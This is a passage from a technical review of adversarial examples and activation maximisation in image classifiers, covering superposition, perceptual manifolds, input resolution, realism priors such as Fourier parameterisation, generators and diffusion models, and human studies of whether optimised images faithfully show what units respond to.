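where a_i is the strength of feature i in the current input and b is a constant. If k is at most n, all the directions can be perpendicular. If k is larger than n, some of them must overlap, and the features are in superposition. This arrangement lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. It works as long as most features are absent from any given input, because each feature that is present slightly raises or lowers the reading of every feature that overlaps with it. A negative bias can cancel this interference while it stays small.

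An attacker can make the interference between overlapping features large. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and every pair overlaps by 0.2, which is about the smallest overlap possible. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.05, with the right signs, raises the target feature's reading by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. A change of the same total length to the target feature alone would raise it by only about 0.5.

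Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether this interference causes adversarial examples. Their small models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model packs more features into each dimension when those features are rarer in the training data. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition in 30 models. They attacked each model with changes 10% as long as the average input and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

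To test the reverse effect, the pair trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension, and in the example shown the average interference between features was half as large. In the small models, therefore, superposition and vulnerability affect each other. But the models trained on the mixture were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

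The evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network or even measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate a network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. They trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that differed in robustness. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that a robust network represents fewer features, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

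They also counted how many latents each image activated. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for images altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method, and 351 for images altered by an attack with many gradient steps. If superposition also explains the results of activation maximisation, an image optimised for one unit should weakly activate many features that are unrelated in real data, which researchers could check by counting active latents. An image produced by such a mixture of features would be a poor guide to the unit's meaning.

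### Everything a network accepts as a cat

The accounts so far concern single inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and define it as

PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of pixel values and c the class. To sample from it, they start from random noise, follow the gradient of log p(c | x), clip the pixel values to the valid range after each step, and stop when the probability exceeds 0.9. This is activation maximisation without a prior, so the paper is in effect a large survey of what an unconstrained search finds.

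The team measures how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio. If λ_j is the variance of the samples along principal component j, the ratio is

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The participation ratio, d, is 3 for three equal variances but only 1.4 for variances of 10, 1 and 1. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for each class, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. The network's figure is a lower bound because the method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples. On ImageNet, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

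The team found the same with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They searched for images that scored at least 0.6 for texts such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real images typically score only about 0.3. The samples looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. A string of meaningless letters gave the same result as the real descriptions.

Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that it also causes adversarial examples. If the set for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. A set with 20 dimensions is missing 3,052, which adds about 509, whereas a set with 3,060 dimensions is missing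 12, which adds 2. An ellipsoid that is too small adds further distance in both cases.

To test this, the team compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to move farther from its starting noise to reach them. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a network that resisted 71% of attacks, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and the ratios for these classes were 140, 133 and 80. In a network that resisted 43%, every class had a ratio of at least 1,397 and people could not recognise the samples.

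Some of the difference between networks and photographs comes from how the team measures it. A network's confidence changes continuously, so strictly speaking the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, and the participation ratio describes only its spread. The samples also begin as noise that varies equally in every direction, and a search that stops early keeps most of that variation. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the same procedure gave a ratio of only 250 for the most robust networks. But those networks usually give real photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%, so a 90% threshold is stricter for them than for ordinary networks. The comparison across networks is also a correlation, and training against attacks could produce both the robustness and the smaller spread without one causing the other.

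Salvatore and colleagues object to the non-robust features account on the grounds that robust networks compress the whole set rather than just ignoring particular features. The two descriptions may be closer than this suggests, because a network that stopped responding to thousands of invisible patterns would also accept far fewer kinds of noise.

### More pixels, smaller changes

The number of pixels may matter in itself. According to several theorems, adversarial examples are inevitable in high-dimensional spaces if the data are spread out widely enough. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether their data met this condition and whether the prediction held. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures that a classifier had to match to the program that made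 them. They reduced each image to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with various designs and defences.

The table shows how large a change was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. It gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset | 64×64 pixels | 400×400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
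| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Measured by squared error, the metric the team reports, the required change became about 6 to more than 20 times smaller. Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digits by interpolation, which adds no real detail. The larger images here contain real detail that the smaller ones lack, and a network can learn to depend on it.

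The theorems do not explain this trend. One of them considers images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. It puts the probability that an image has an adversarial example, or is already misclassified, at no less than

1 − U·e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where γ is the mean squared change and U is the highest density of the class. If U stays bounded, this approaches certainty as n grows. To estimate U, the team measured the smallest box, aligned with the principal components, that contains all the images of a class. The box's volume shrank as e^(−λn), and for the seeds λ itself rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. The density must therefore be at least e^(λn), which is so large that the formula gives a number below zero and predicts nothing. The estimate is rough, because the team needed more images than it had and created most of them by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals.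 But λ is thousands of times larger than πγ, so moderate errors would not rescue the theorem.

The attacks in the table could end at any wrong class, whereas activation maximisation usually aims at a particular one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that aiming at a chosen class required two to four times as much squared error on average. For food, the factor fell from 3.6 in the smallest images to 2.6 in the largest. An unconstrained search should therefore easily reach most classes in a large image. The team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the images or the networks.

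### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these accounts explain different things. The off-manifold account describes where an unconstrained search usually ends. The non-robust features account concerns what the network responds to there, and superposition concerns how the network stores those features. The perceptual manifold describes how much of the input space produces the same response. Higher resolution could strengthen all these effects and also add unused or weakly weighted directions like those in the linear and untrained-direction accounts.

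Only the strongest versions of these claims conflict. Low density is not necessary for adversarial examples, because they occur in the spheres dataset at points that do not have low density. It is also not enough to cause a wrong answer, since the classifier in the PixelDefend experiments labelled most noisy images correctly despite their low density.

The most important question for activation maximisation is whether a strange image shows something the network learned from real data or only an accident of its weights. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test this. A researcher would optimise images from noise for every class of one network, train a second network on those images alone, and test it on real photographs. If the second network's accuracy was well above chance, that would mean the images contain patterns that occur in photographs. Accuracy at chance would suggest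 that they exploit peculiarities of the first network, such as accidental overlaps or leftover random weights.

A positive result would not rule out superposition. Gorton and Lewis explain the original relabelling result by suggesting that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features. Testing their account would require changing the amount of superposition in a real network while keeping its training data and accuracy the same. A similar test of Salvatore and colleagues' account would be to shrink the set of images a network accepts for each class without training it on attacks. If the network became more robust, the size of that set would be a cause of adversarial examples; otherwise, it would be a side effect of whatever makes networks robust.

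## Keeping optimised images realistic

The experiments with spheres and letters showed that a search restricted to realistic inputs can still find misclassified ones. Most work on feature visualisation nevertheless tries to keep the search near real data, because people can recognise realistic images. It adds a prior, which is a term or constraint that favours realistic images and stands in for the missing p(x).

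### Adding p(x) to the update

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, derived one update that covers many of these methods. Suppose a researcher wants images that are typical of class c, not just the input with the highest score. Such images follow the distribution p(x | y = c), which Bayes' rule breaks down into

p(x | y = c) = p(x) · p(y = c | x) / p(y = c)

The denominator does not depend on x, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

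∂log p(x | y = c)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x

A Langevin sampler draws samples from a distribution by repeatedly taking a small step up this gradient and adding Gaussian noise. The exact version then accepts or rejects each step by comparing values of p(x), which nobody can calculate for photographs. The team therefore accepted every step, an approximation that improves as the steps get smaller. They also gave each part its own multiplier, because this worked better in their tests:

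x ← x + ε₁·∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂·∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a more realistic one, whatever its class. The ε₂ term moves it towards class c, and the noise keeps the search from settling at a single peak.

Unconstrained gradient ascent is the setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0). A flat p(x) gives the same update because its gradient is zero everywhere, so an unconstrained search in effect treats every arrangement of pixels as equally probable.

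L2 decay, which shrinks the image a little at every step, is the setting (λ, 1, 0). It assumes that images follow a Gaussian distribution around the average image, which the researcher subtracts so that it lies at zero. Then log p(x) is −‖x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient is −x/σ². With 1/σ² absorbed into λ, the update becomes

x ← (1 − λ)x + ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x

The penalty λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues used has the same effect.

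The derivation also suggests which score to raise. It contains the log-probability of the class, whose gradient is

∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j p_j·∂S_j/∂x

where S_j are the logits and p_j the probabilities. The gradient of the probability itself is this expression multiplied by p_c. If a search starts from noise with p_c = 0.001, its first steps are therefore a thousand times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier researchers got poor pictures when they maximised the probability, and they recommend its logarithm instead.

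### How much a penalty removes

The linear target from the earlier example shows how a prior can fall short. It was

f = 2s + 0.1·(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₂₅₀₀)

where real data vary along s but never along any t. Suppose that L2 decay subtracts κ/2 times the square of every coordinate. Each coordinate stops where the slope of the penalty equals its weight, so s stops at 2/κ and each t at 0.1/κ. The data direction then adds 4/κ to the target, and the unused directions together add 2,500 × 0.1 × 0.1/κ = 25/κ. The unused directions therefore supply 86% of the activation whatever the value of κ. Stronger decay only makes the same picture fainter.

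A better prior might let s vary freely up to 1, the largest value in real data, and penalise only the unused directions. The data direction can then add at most 2 × 1 = 2. With κ = 10, each t stops at only 0.1/10 = 0.01, but all 2,500 together still add 2,500 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2.5.

It is also hard to tell from this prior that anything is wrong. A penalty of (κ/2)t² corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 1/κ, and the whole displacement lowers that Gaussian's density only by a factor of e^1.25, or about 3.5. The value of κ would have to be 125 for the unused directions to add only a tenth of what the data direction adds. Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead of the search.

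### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

Many early priors were simple rules about what photographs look like. Some of them have no explicit formula for p(x). In that case the search applies an operation r, such as a slight blur, before every step:

x ← r(x) + ε₂·∂f/∂x

The table lists the most common priors. The two based on Fourier waves are the subject of the next part.

| Prior | What the search does | What this suppresses |
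|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Shrinks all pixel values towards the average image | Extreme pixel values |
| Gaussian blur | Blurs the image slightly at every step | Fine noise, but also sharp edges |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine noise, with less harm to edges |
| Jitter, rotation and scaling | Shifts, turns or resizes the image at random before each step | Patterns that work only at one exact position or size |
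| Fourier parameterisation | Adjusts waves instead of pixels, with larger steps for coarse waves | Rapid growth of fine patterns |
| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | Moves the waves but keeps their strengths | An unnatural balance of coarse and fine detail |

Blurring weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones, whereas L2 decay weakens all patterns by the same factor. Suppose the gradient adds an amount g to a wave pattern at every step, and r multiplies the pattern by m. The pattern settles at a strength of g/(1 − m). A blur with a standard deviation of half a pixel gives m ≈ 0.29 for stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel and m ≈ 0.998 for a wave 50 pixels long, so the stripes settle at about 1.4g and the long wave at about 500g.

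Total variation, in one common form, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, a row of 100 pixels with a single edge from black to white has a total variation of 1, while a row that alternates between black and white has a total variation of 99. The edge has the same total variation whether it is sharp or gradual, so penalising total variation does not blur it.

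Random transformations change the optimisation target instead of restricting the image directly. The search must raise the unit's average activation over many shifted, rotated or resized copies of the image. A pattern that excites the unit in one position but inhibits it a pixel away does not raise this average.

However, a smooth change is not necessarily meaningful. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) looked for small changes to AI-generated paintings that would move them along the main directions in which CLIP's image representations vary. He limited the size of the changes and penalised their total variation. In the four examples he reports, no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people could hardly see the difference. Yet one image moved from 0.03 to 0.43 along the first direction, on a map where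 AI-generated and human paintings form visibly separate groups.

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that these priors match only the local statistics of photographs. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may have natural colours and smooth surfaces but consist of scattered pieces of pepper. Some researchers tried to get one coherent object by concentrating the changes near the centre of the image, or by starting from an average of real photographs. This helped somewhat but added more settings to tune, and the results still looked very different from photographs.

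### Changing the coordinates of the search

The choice of which numbers to adjust can also make a search favour realistic images. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert introduced the Fourier parameterisation, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate between pixels. Gradient ascent then adjusts the waves instead of the pixels.

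Zhu and Cangelosi, who use this method, write that the wave description inherently suppresses fine noise. But describing the image differently is not enough. The Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a constant factor, so a plain gradient step on unscaled waves changes the image exactly as a step on the pixels would. The benefit comes from scaling the waves. If the search stores each wave's strength as z_k and multiplies it by s_k when drawing the image, a step changes the drawn wave by

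η · s_k² · g_k

where g_k is the gradient for that wave. With s_k = 1/k, a wave of frequency 100 changes 10,000 times more slowly than one of frequency 1 with the same gradient.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtain a similar effect without waves. They build an image from layers P_r of increasing resolution, from a single pixel up to 224×224, and optimise all the layers at once:

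image = ½ + ½·tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

The tanh keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Each value in a coarse layer controls a block of pixels. With the simplest resizing, one value in the 28×28 layer sets 64 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. The block moves quickly when all 64 gradients have the same sign, but if they alternate in sign, they cancel out and only the finest layer can produce the pattern.

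Optimising pixels directly to increase CLIP's measure of similarity between an image and a text produced adversarial patterns. Random shifts, added noise and averaging over three CLIP models gave the images some structure, and the layers then made them coherent. Together, these techniques needed only 100 steps to produce recognisable volcanoes and winter streets. In the example analysed, the balance of coarse and fine detail was close to that of a photograph. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the method because images from an unconstrained search transfer poorly to other models.

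The scaled waves and the layers change which images the search reaches first, but they don't exclude any image, since the finest layer alone can represent every possible one. A long enough search might therefore still arrive at noise.

The method also revealed that CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the written words of the description. A prior on realism alone does not prevent this, because a photograph of a sign that reads "volcano" is realistic. Fort and Whitaker therefore added "Optical Character Recognition" as a second text with a negative weight.

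MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), a method from 2023, excludes some images by fixing part of the description of each wave that makes up an image. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets the magnitudes to those of natural images and optimises only the phases. This does not guarantee a natural image, because randomly scrambling a photograph's phases leaves every magnitude unchanged but turns the picture into cloudy noise. Fixing the magnitudes also removes only about half of an image's free numbers, which leaves roughly 75,000 for a colour image of 224×224 pixels. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) therefore overstate the effect of MACO in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* when they write that it ensures the result "remains within the natural image distribution".

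Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO to show what a classifier relied on when it labelled a photograph. They optimised an image to excite the six units that had contributed most to the label. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, recovered the original class from 92% of these images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When the team optimised SAE latents instead of the transformer's own units, its figure rose to 99%. The constraint on the magnitudes was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of target. For ResNet-50, switching to latents lowered the figure to 83%.

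### Searching through a generator

A network that generates images can make an optimised image more like a photograph than any simple rule can. Deep Generator Network Activation Maximization (DGN-AM), which Nguyen and several co-authors published in 2016, adjusts a generator's input code instead of the pixels. The generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image G(h), and the network under study scores that image.

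The team trained G to reverse part of AlexNet. An encoder E, consisting of AlexNet's layers up to the first fully connected one, turned a photograph into a code, and G had to reconstruct the photograph from it. Three measures of error guided the training. Two compared the pixels and the AlexNet features of the reconstruction with those of the original. The third came from a second network that learned to tell reconstructions from photographs, so that G had to learn to fool it. After training, G stayed fixed, and the search updated only the code:

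h ← (1 − λ)h + ε₂·∂log p(y = c | G(h))/∂h

This is the (λ, 1, 0) setting again, applied to codes. By the chain rule, the gradient for h passes back through the generator G, so only directions in which G can change its image matter. At any point there are at most 4,096 of these, compared with 154,587 pixel values in a 227×227 image. If G could produce only real images, the 2,500 unused directions in the linear example would contribute nothing.

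DGN-AM produced much more natural images than earlier methods, but its images lacked diversity. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every image was a close-up of a flower head against a green background. The images resembled the nine real photographs that activated the cardoon unit most strongly, while randomly chosen cardoon photographs varied much more. This uniformity is to be expected, because a search for a maximum favours the highest-scoring images over lower-scoring ones that also belong to the class.

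In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe two remedies. One starts the search from the averages of different groups of training images. The other raises the activation of a second unit along with the first, so that "bird" with "apron" gives a different bird from "bird" with "candles". *Plug & Play Generative Networks* added a learned prior and a little noise.

### Denoisers as priors

The update needs only the gradient of log p(x), not p(x) itself, and a denoising autoencoder can estimate that gradient. This is a network R that learns to restore inputs to which someone has added Gaussian noise of variance σ². For small σ,

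∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The correction that the denoiser makes thus points towards more probable inputs. A case with a single coordinate shows why. Suppose that real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. The best guess at the original value, given a noisy value x, is R(x) = x·v/(v + σ²). Substituting this into the formula gives

(R(x) − x) / σ² = −x / (v + σ²)

As σ shrinks, this approaches −x/v, the exact gradient of log p(x).

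In a direction in which the data don't vary, v is 0 and the pull towards the data is −x/σ², so the denoiser penalises movement strongly where a penalty is needed. With σ = 0.1, κ is 100 in every such direction but only about 1 in a direction where the data have a variance of 1. In the linear example, the directions without variation would then add 0.25 to the target, and the data direction would add about 4.

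A real denoiser has to learn all this from examples, which Nguyen and colleagues found hard. When they used a denoiser for pixels, their images became blurry over time and changed very little in hundreds of steps. A seven-layer denoiser for DGN-AM's codes gave results much like those of DGN-AM itself.

They had more success when they treated the generator and encoder together as the autoencoder. At each step, the system drew the code as an image, encoded the image again, and moved the code a little towards the result:

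h ← h + ε₁·(E(G(h)) − h) + ε₂·∂log p(y = c | G(h))/∂h + N(0, ε₃²)

The setting (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) produced the best images. With ε₁ at zero, the search for "planetarium" stayed on one building. With a small ε₁, it moved from one planetarium to another, but when ε₁ was too large, it drifted to generic images unrelated to the class.

These numbers do not fit the theory very well. The class term's multiplier is 100,000 times the prior's, and the noise is practically zero, so the process resembles gradient ascent with a weak pull towards realistic codes more than sampling from p(x | y = c). The team also trained their best version without noise, although the denoiser formula assumes it. The derivation motivated a working method but does not fully explain the results.

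An independent classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the generated images, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. The generated images were also less diverse within each class, scoring 0.23 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.10 for real ones. They were still diverse enough to reveal different things that excite a single hidden unit. For a unit that other researchers had identified as a face detector, the method produced human faces, dogs' faces and houses whose windows resembled eyes.

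The generator produced convincing images of hotel rooms and alleys, although it had not been trained on those classes. But it did not rule out fooling examples. When the team replaced the classifier with an image-captioning network, some of the images that scored highly for a caption were unrecognisable. Captions about giraffes or people, which were not among the generator's training classes, often gave poor images.

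### Diffusion models

Diffusion models create images by removing noise in many small steps, so they too supply an estimate of the gradient of log p(x). Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to extend the idea behind p(x)p(y | x) to hidden units and SAE latents, which have no class probabilities. Let s(x) be the activation to be explained. The team looks for a distribution q over images that stays as close as possible to p while the average activation reaches a chosen level m:

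minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero, with a multiplier β for the constraint, gives

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If s(x) is log p(y = c | x) and β is 1, this is p(x | y = c) again. A larger β demands a higher activation and moves q further from real images.

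Zhou and colleagues sample from q instead of looking for its highest point. Maximising q removes everything that does not contribute to the target, including the variation that makes an image look real. For example, if the starting distribution is the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the target is the activation along one direction w of length 1, and β is 5, then q is a Gaussian of the same width centred on 5w. Its highest point, 5w, has a length of 5 and no variation in any other direction, like a nearly plain grey image. Samples from q have the same activation on average but a length of about 55.7, close to the 55.4 of ordinary samples.

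The same framework covers collections of top real images, which keep p(x) where the activation is above some threshold and discard the rest. For the same average activation, q is always at least as close to p as this thresholded version is, because the team defined q that way. In a two-dimensional test at the highest activation level the team tried, the distance from p was 0.51 for q and 0.62 for the thresholded version, on a scale from 0 to 1. This confirms the mathematics but does not show that people learn more from samples of q. The team's sampler, EnergyDPS, adds the gradient of the activation to the steps of a diffusion model. They apply it to SAE-like features of DINOv3, a large vision model.

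*DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model differently, searching for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produce images that excite the chosen units. The images are realistic because Stable Diffusion generates them in its usual way, but the search is limited to what a prompt can describe. Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck, and it should matter most for units that respond to textures or shapes without a name.

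*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies features inside a diffusion model. The optimisation adjusts the compressed code that the model's decoder turns into an image. It starts from an image already steered towards the feature and adds noise to match one selected stage of denoising. The starting image also acts as a prior, so it may account for some of what the final image shows.

### Matching the activations of real images

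*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximises the target. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class; for a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most. An image that repeats a dog's ear twenty times produces far more high activations than a photograph of a dog, so it matches the references poorly.

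To compare two distributions, the method sorts the activations of each channel (a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions). Suppose the values in the optimised image are 3, 0 and 5, and those in a reference image are 1, 4 and 2. Sorted, they become 0, 3, 5 and 1, 2, 4, so the method matches 0 with 1, 3 with 2, and 5 with 4. The mean squared difference is 1, and gradient descent on the pixels reduces it. If there are several reference images, the method first averages their sorted values.

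For hidden units, the team also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, which removes most of the background. Without this step, a unit that detects beaks would get references full of grass, because photographs of birds often contain it.

The team tested whether the images show the right class by using CLIP to classify them into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. DeepInversion, one of the methods in the comparison, also uses feature statistics but raises the class score directly.

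| Network | Real photographs | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 2.8% | 7.2% | – | 63.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% | – | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 10.3% | 17.5% | – | 56.0% |

CLIP classifies VITAL's images far more accurately than the other methods' images on every network. On ViT-L-16, it even classifies them more accurately than real photographs, although they are easy to tell apart from photographs. CLIP's accuracy therefore measures how recognisable the class is rather than how realistic the image is.

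A second measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of generated and real images, and lower values are better. For ResNet50, DeepInversion scored 36, VITAL 59 and MACO 361. This comparison favours methods that work by matching features, as Görgün and colleagues partly acknowledge. The two measures can also give conflicting results. When VITAL used 5 reference images instead of 50, its FID improved to 40, but CLIP's accuracy fell to 57.6%.

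The results for hidden units show that a prior can greatly reduce the activation a search reaches. The team compared optimised images for 90 units of ResNet50 with the 50 real images that excited each unit most. A VITAL image excited its unit more than a real image did in about 56% of comparisons, a Fourier image in 31% and a MACO image in 26%. These searches therefore ended well below the highest activation an image can produce.

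In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images as closer to a given class name or to given reference images than the other methods' images. Participants also described images in their own words without knowing the class. A language model measured how similar these descriptions were to the true class names, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other method's, on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

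The images are still not photorealistic. Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to Édouard Manet's paintings. They suggest using diffusion models to make the images look more like photographs, but warn that these models might add artefacts of their own, which would make the images less faithful to the network under study.

VITAL's main weakness is the arrangement of parts. Participants found complex scenes, such as those for "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance", harder to interpret, and the image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure. Sorting probably contributes, because it discards the position of every activation. A face with its eyes and mouth in the wrong places could have nearly the same sorted values in a layer as a normal face. For ViT-L-32, some classes, including "scorpion" and "water snake", are not clearly visible. Participants were also less sure about the images for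 hidden units in ResNet50.

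## Whether a realistic image shows what the unit responds to

An optimised image can look like a photograph and still mislead people about what the unit responds to. An image is realistic if it resembles real data, and faithful if it shows the features that drive the unit when the network processes real data. Priors are mostly designed to make images realistic, which does not guarantee that the images are faithful.

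*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a realistic image does not show what a unit responds to. Suppose that all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and that the unit responds to grass and ignores cows. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would make the unit look like a cow detector.

A Gaussian model shows how a prior can add the cow. Let g measure the grass in an image and c the cow, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The unit computes f = g. A search that maximises β·f(x) + log p(x), where β sets how much the activation counts, ends at

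x* = β·Σ·w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the data and w holds the unit's weights, which are 1 for grass and 0 for cow. With β = 3, the result has g = 3 and c = 2.7. The cow comes entirely from the prior, even though the prior in this example models the data perfectly. Sampling images instead of maximising would scatter them around the same point.

A search limited only by the length of x would return grass alone. An image with g = 3 and c = 0 has the same activation and shows exactly what the unit responds to, but it is very unrealistic. Among images with g = 3, c has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so an image with no cow is about six standard deviations below the mean.

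Collections of real images have the same problem as the prior. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found that the photograph scoring highest on an ImageNet classifier's "Siberian husky" logit belonged to the class "dogsled". They suspected that the logit also responds to snow. The photographs alone cannot show whether it does, because huskies and snow often appear together. A generator trained on such photographs might draw snow whether or not the logit responds to it.

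An image that strongly activates a unit may also fail to show what the network uses the unit for. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) therefore select real images by how much the unit contributed to a prediction. One unit can then have different example images for different classes.

### Regularisation as interpretation

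Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that regularisation is already an interpretation. A prior expresses the unit's response in terms of natural images, so the regularised image tends to look like something recognisable even if what the unit detects corresponds to nothing people recognise.

Offert's main example is a project by Gabriel Goh, who applied a generator-based search to open_nsfw, Yahoo's classifier for pornographic images. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that the training data had probably included such landscapes as negative examples. Offert takes this to mean that the classifier contained a specific idea of a safe picture, which its users could not see without the training data. The generator may also have contributed to the scenery,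 because the search can return only images that the generator can produce. Offert recommends showing many images for each internal state instead of one.

An image optimised without a prior can also mislead. In the earlier linear example, an unconstrained search got most of its activation from directions in which real data never vary, so the resulting image would be neither realistic nor faithful to the unit's behaviour on real data. Offert's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust regularised images, but not a reason to trust unregularised ones more.

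### Whether the images help people predict activations

If an image is faithful and people can read it, it should help them predict how the unit responds to new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this benefit explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people predict the activations of GoogLeNet's channels. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. These reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the Fourier method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top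 of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose which would activate it more.

Participants did better with photographs and were also faster and more confident. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others. It also made little difference whether the team chose channels at random or picked ones whose synthetic images seemed especially clear.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage as references because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability research is mainly concerned with how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good answer to the question of faithfulness as defined here, but people might still learn more about other inputs from synthetic images.

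Olah and his co-authors had made a stronger claim for synthetic images, writing that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". If so, a synthetic image in the cow example should show only grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a square of 90×90 pixels in each. In one copy, the square lay where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The team recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups, which saw different reference images or none.

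| Task | Photographs as references | Synthetic references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two photographs, 9 highest and 9 lowest references, 10 people | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| The same task in a second experiment, 23 people | 91% | 72% | – |
| The same task with only one high-activation reference | 73% | 64% | – |
| Choosing between two covered copies of a photograph | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

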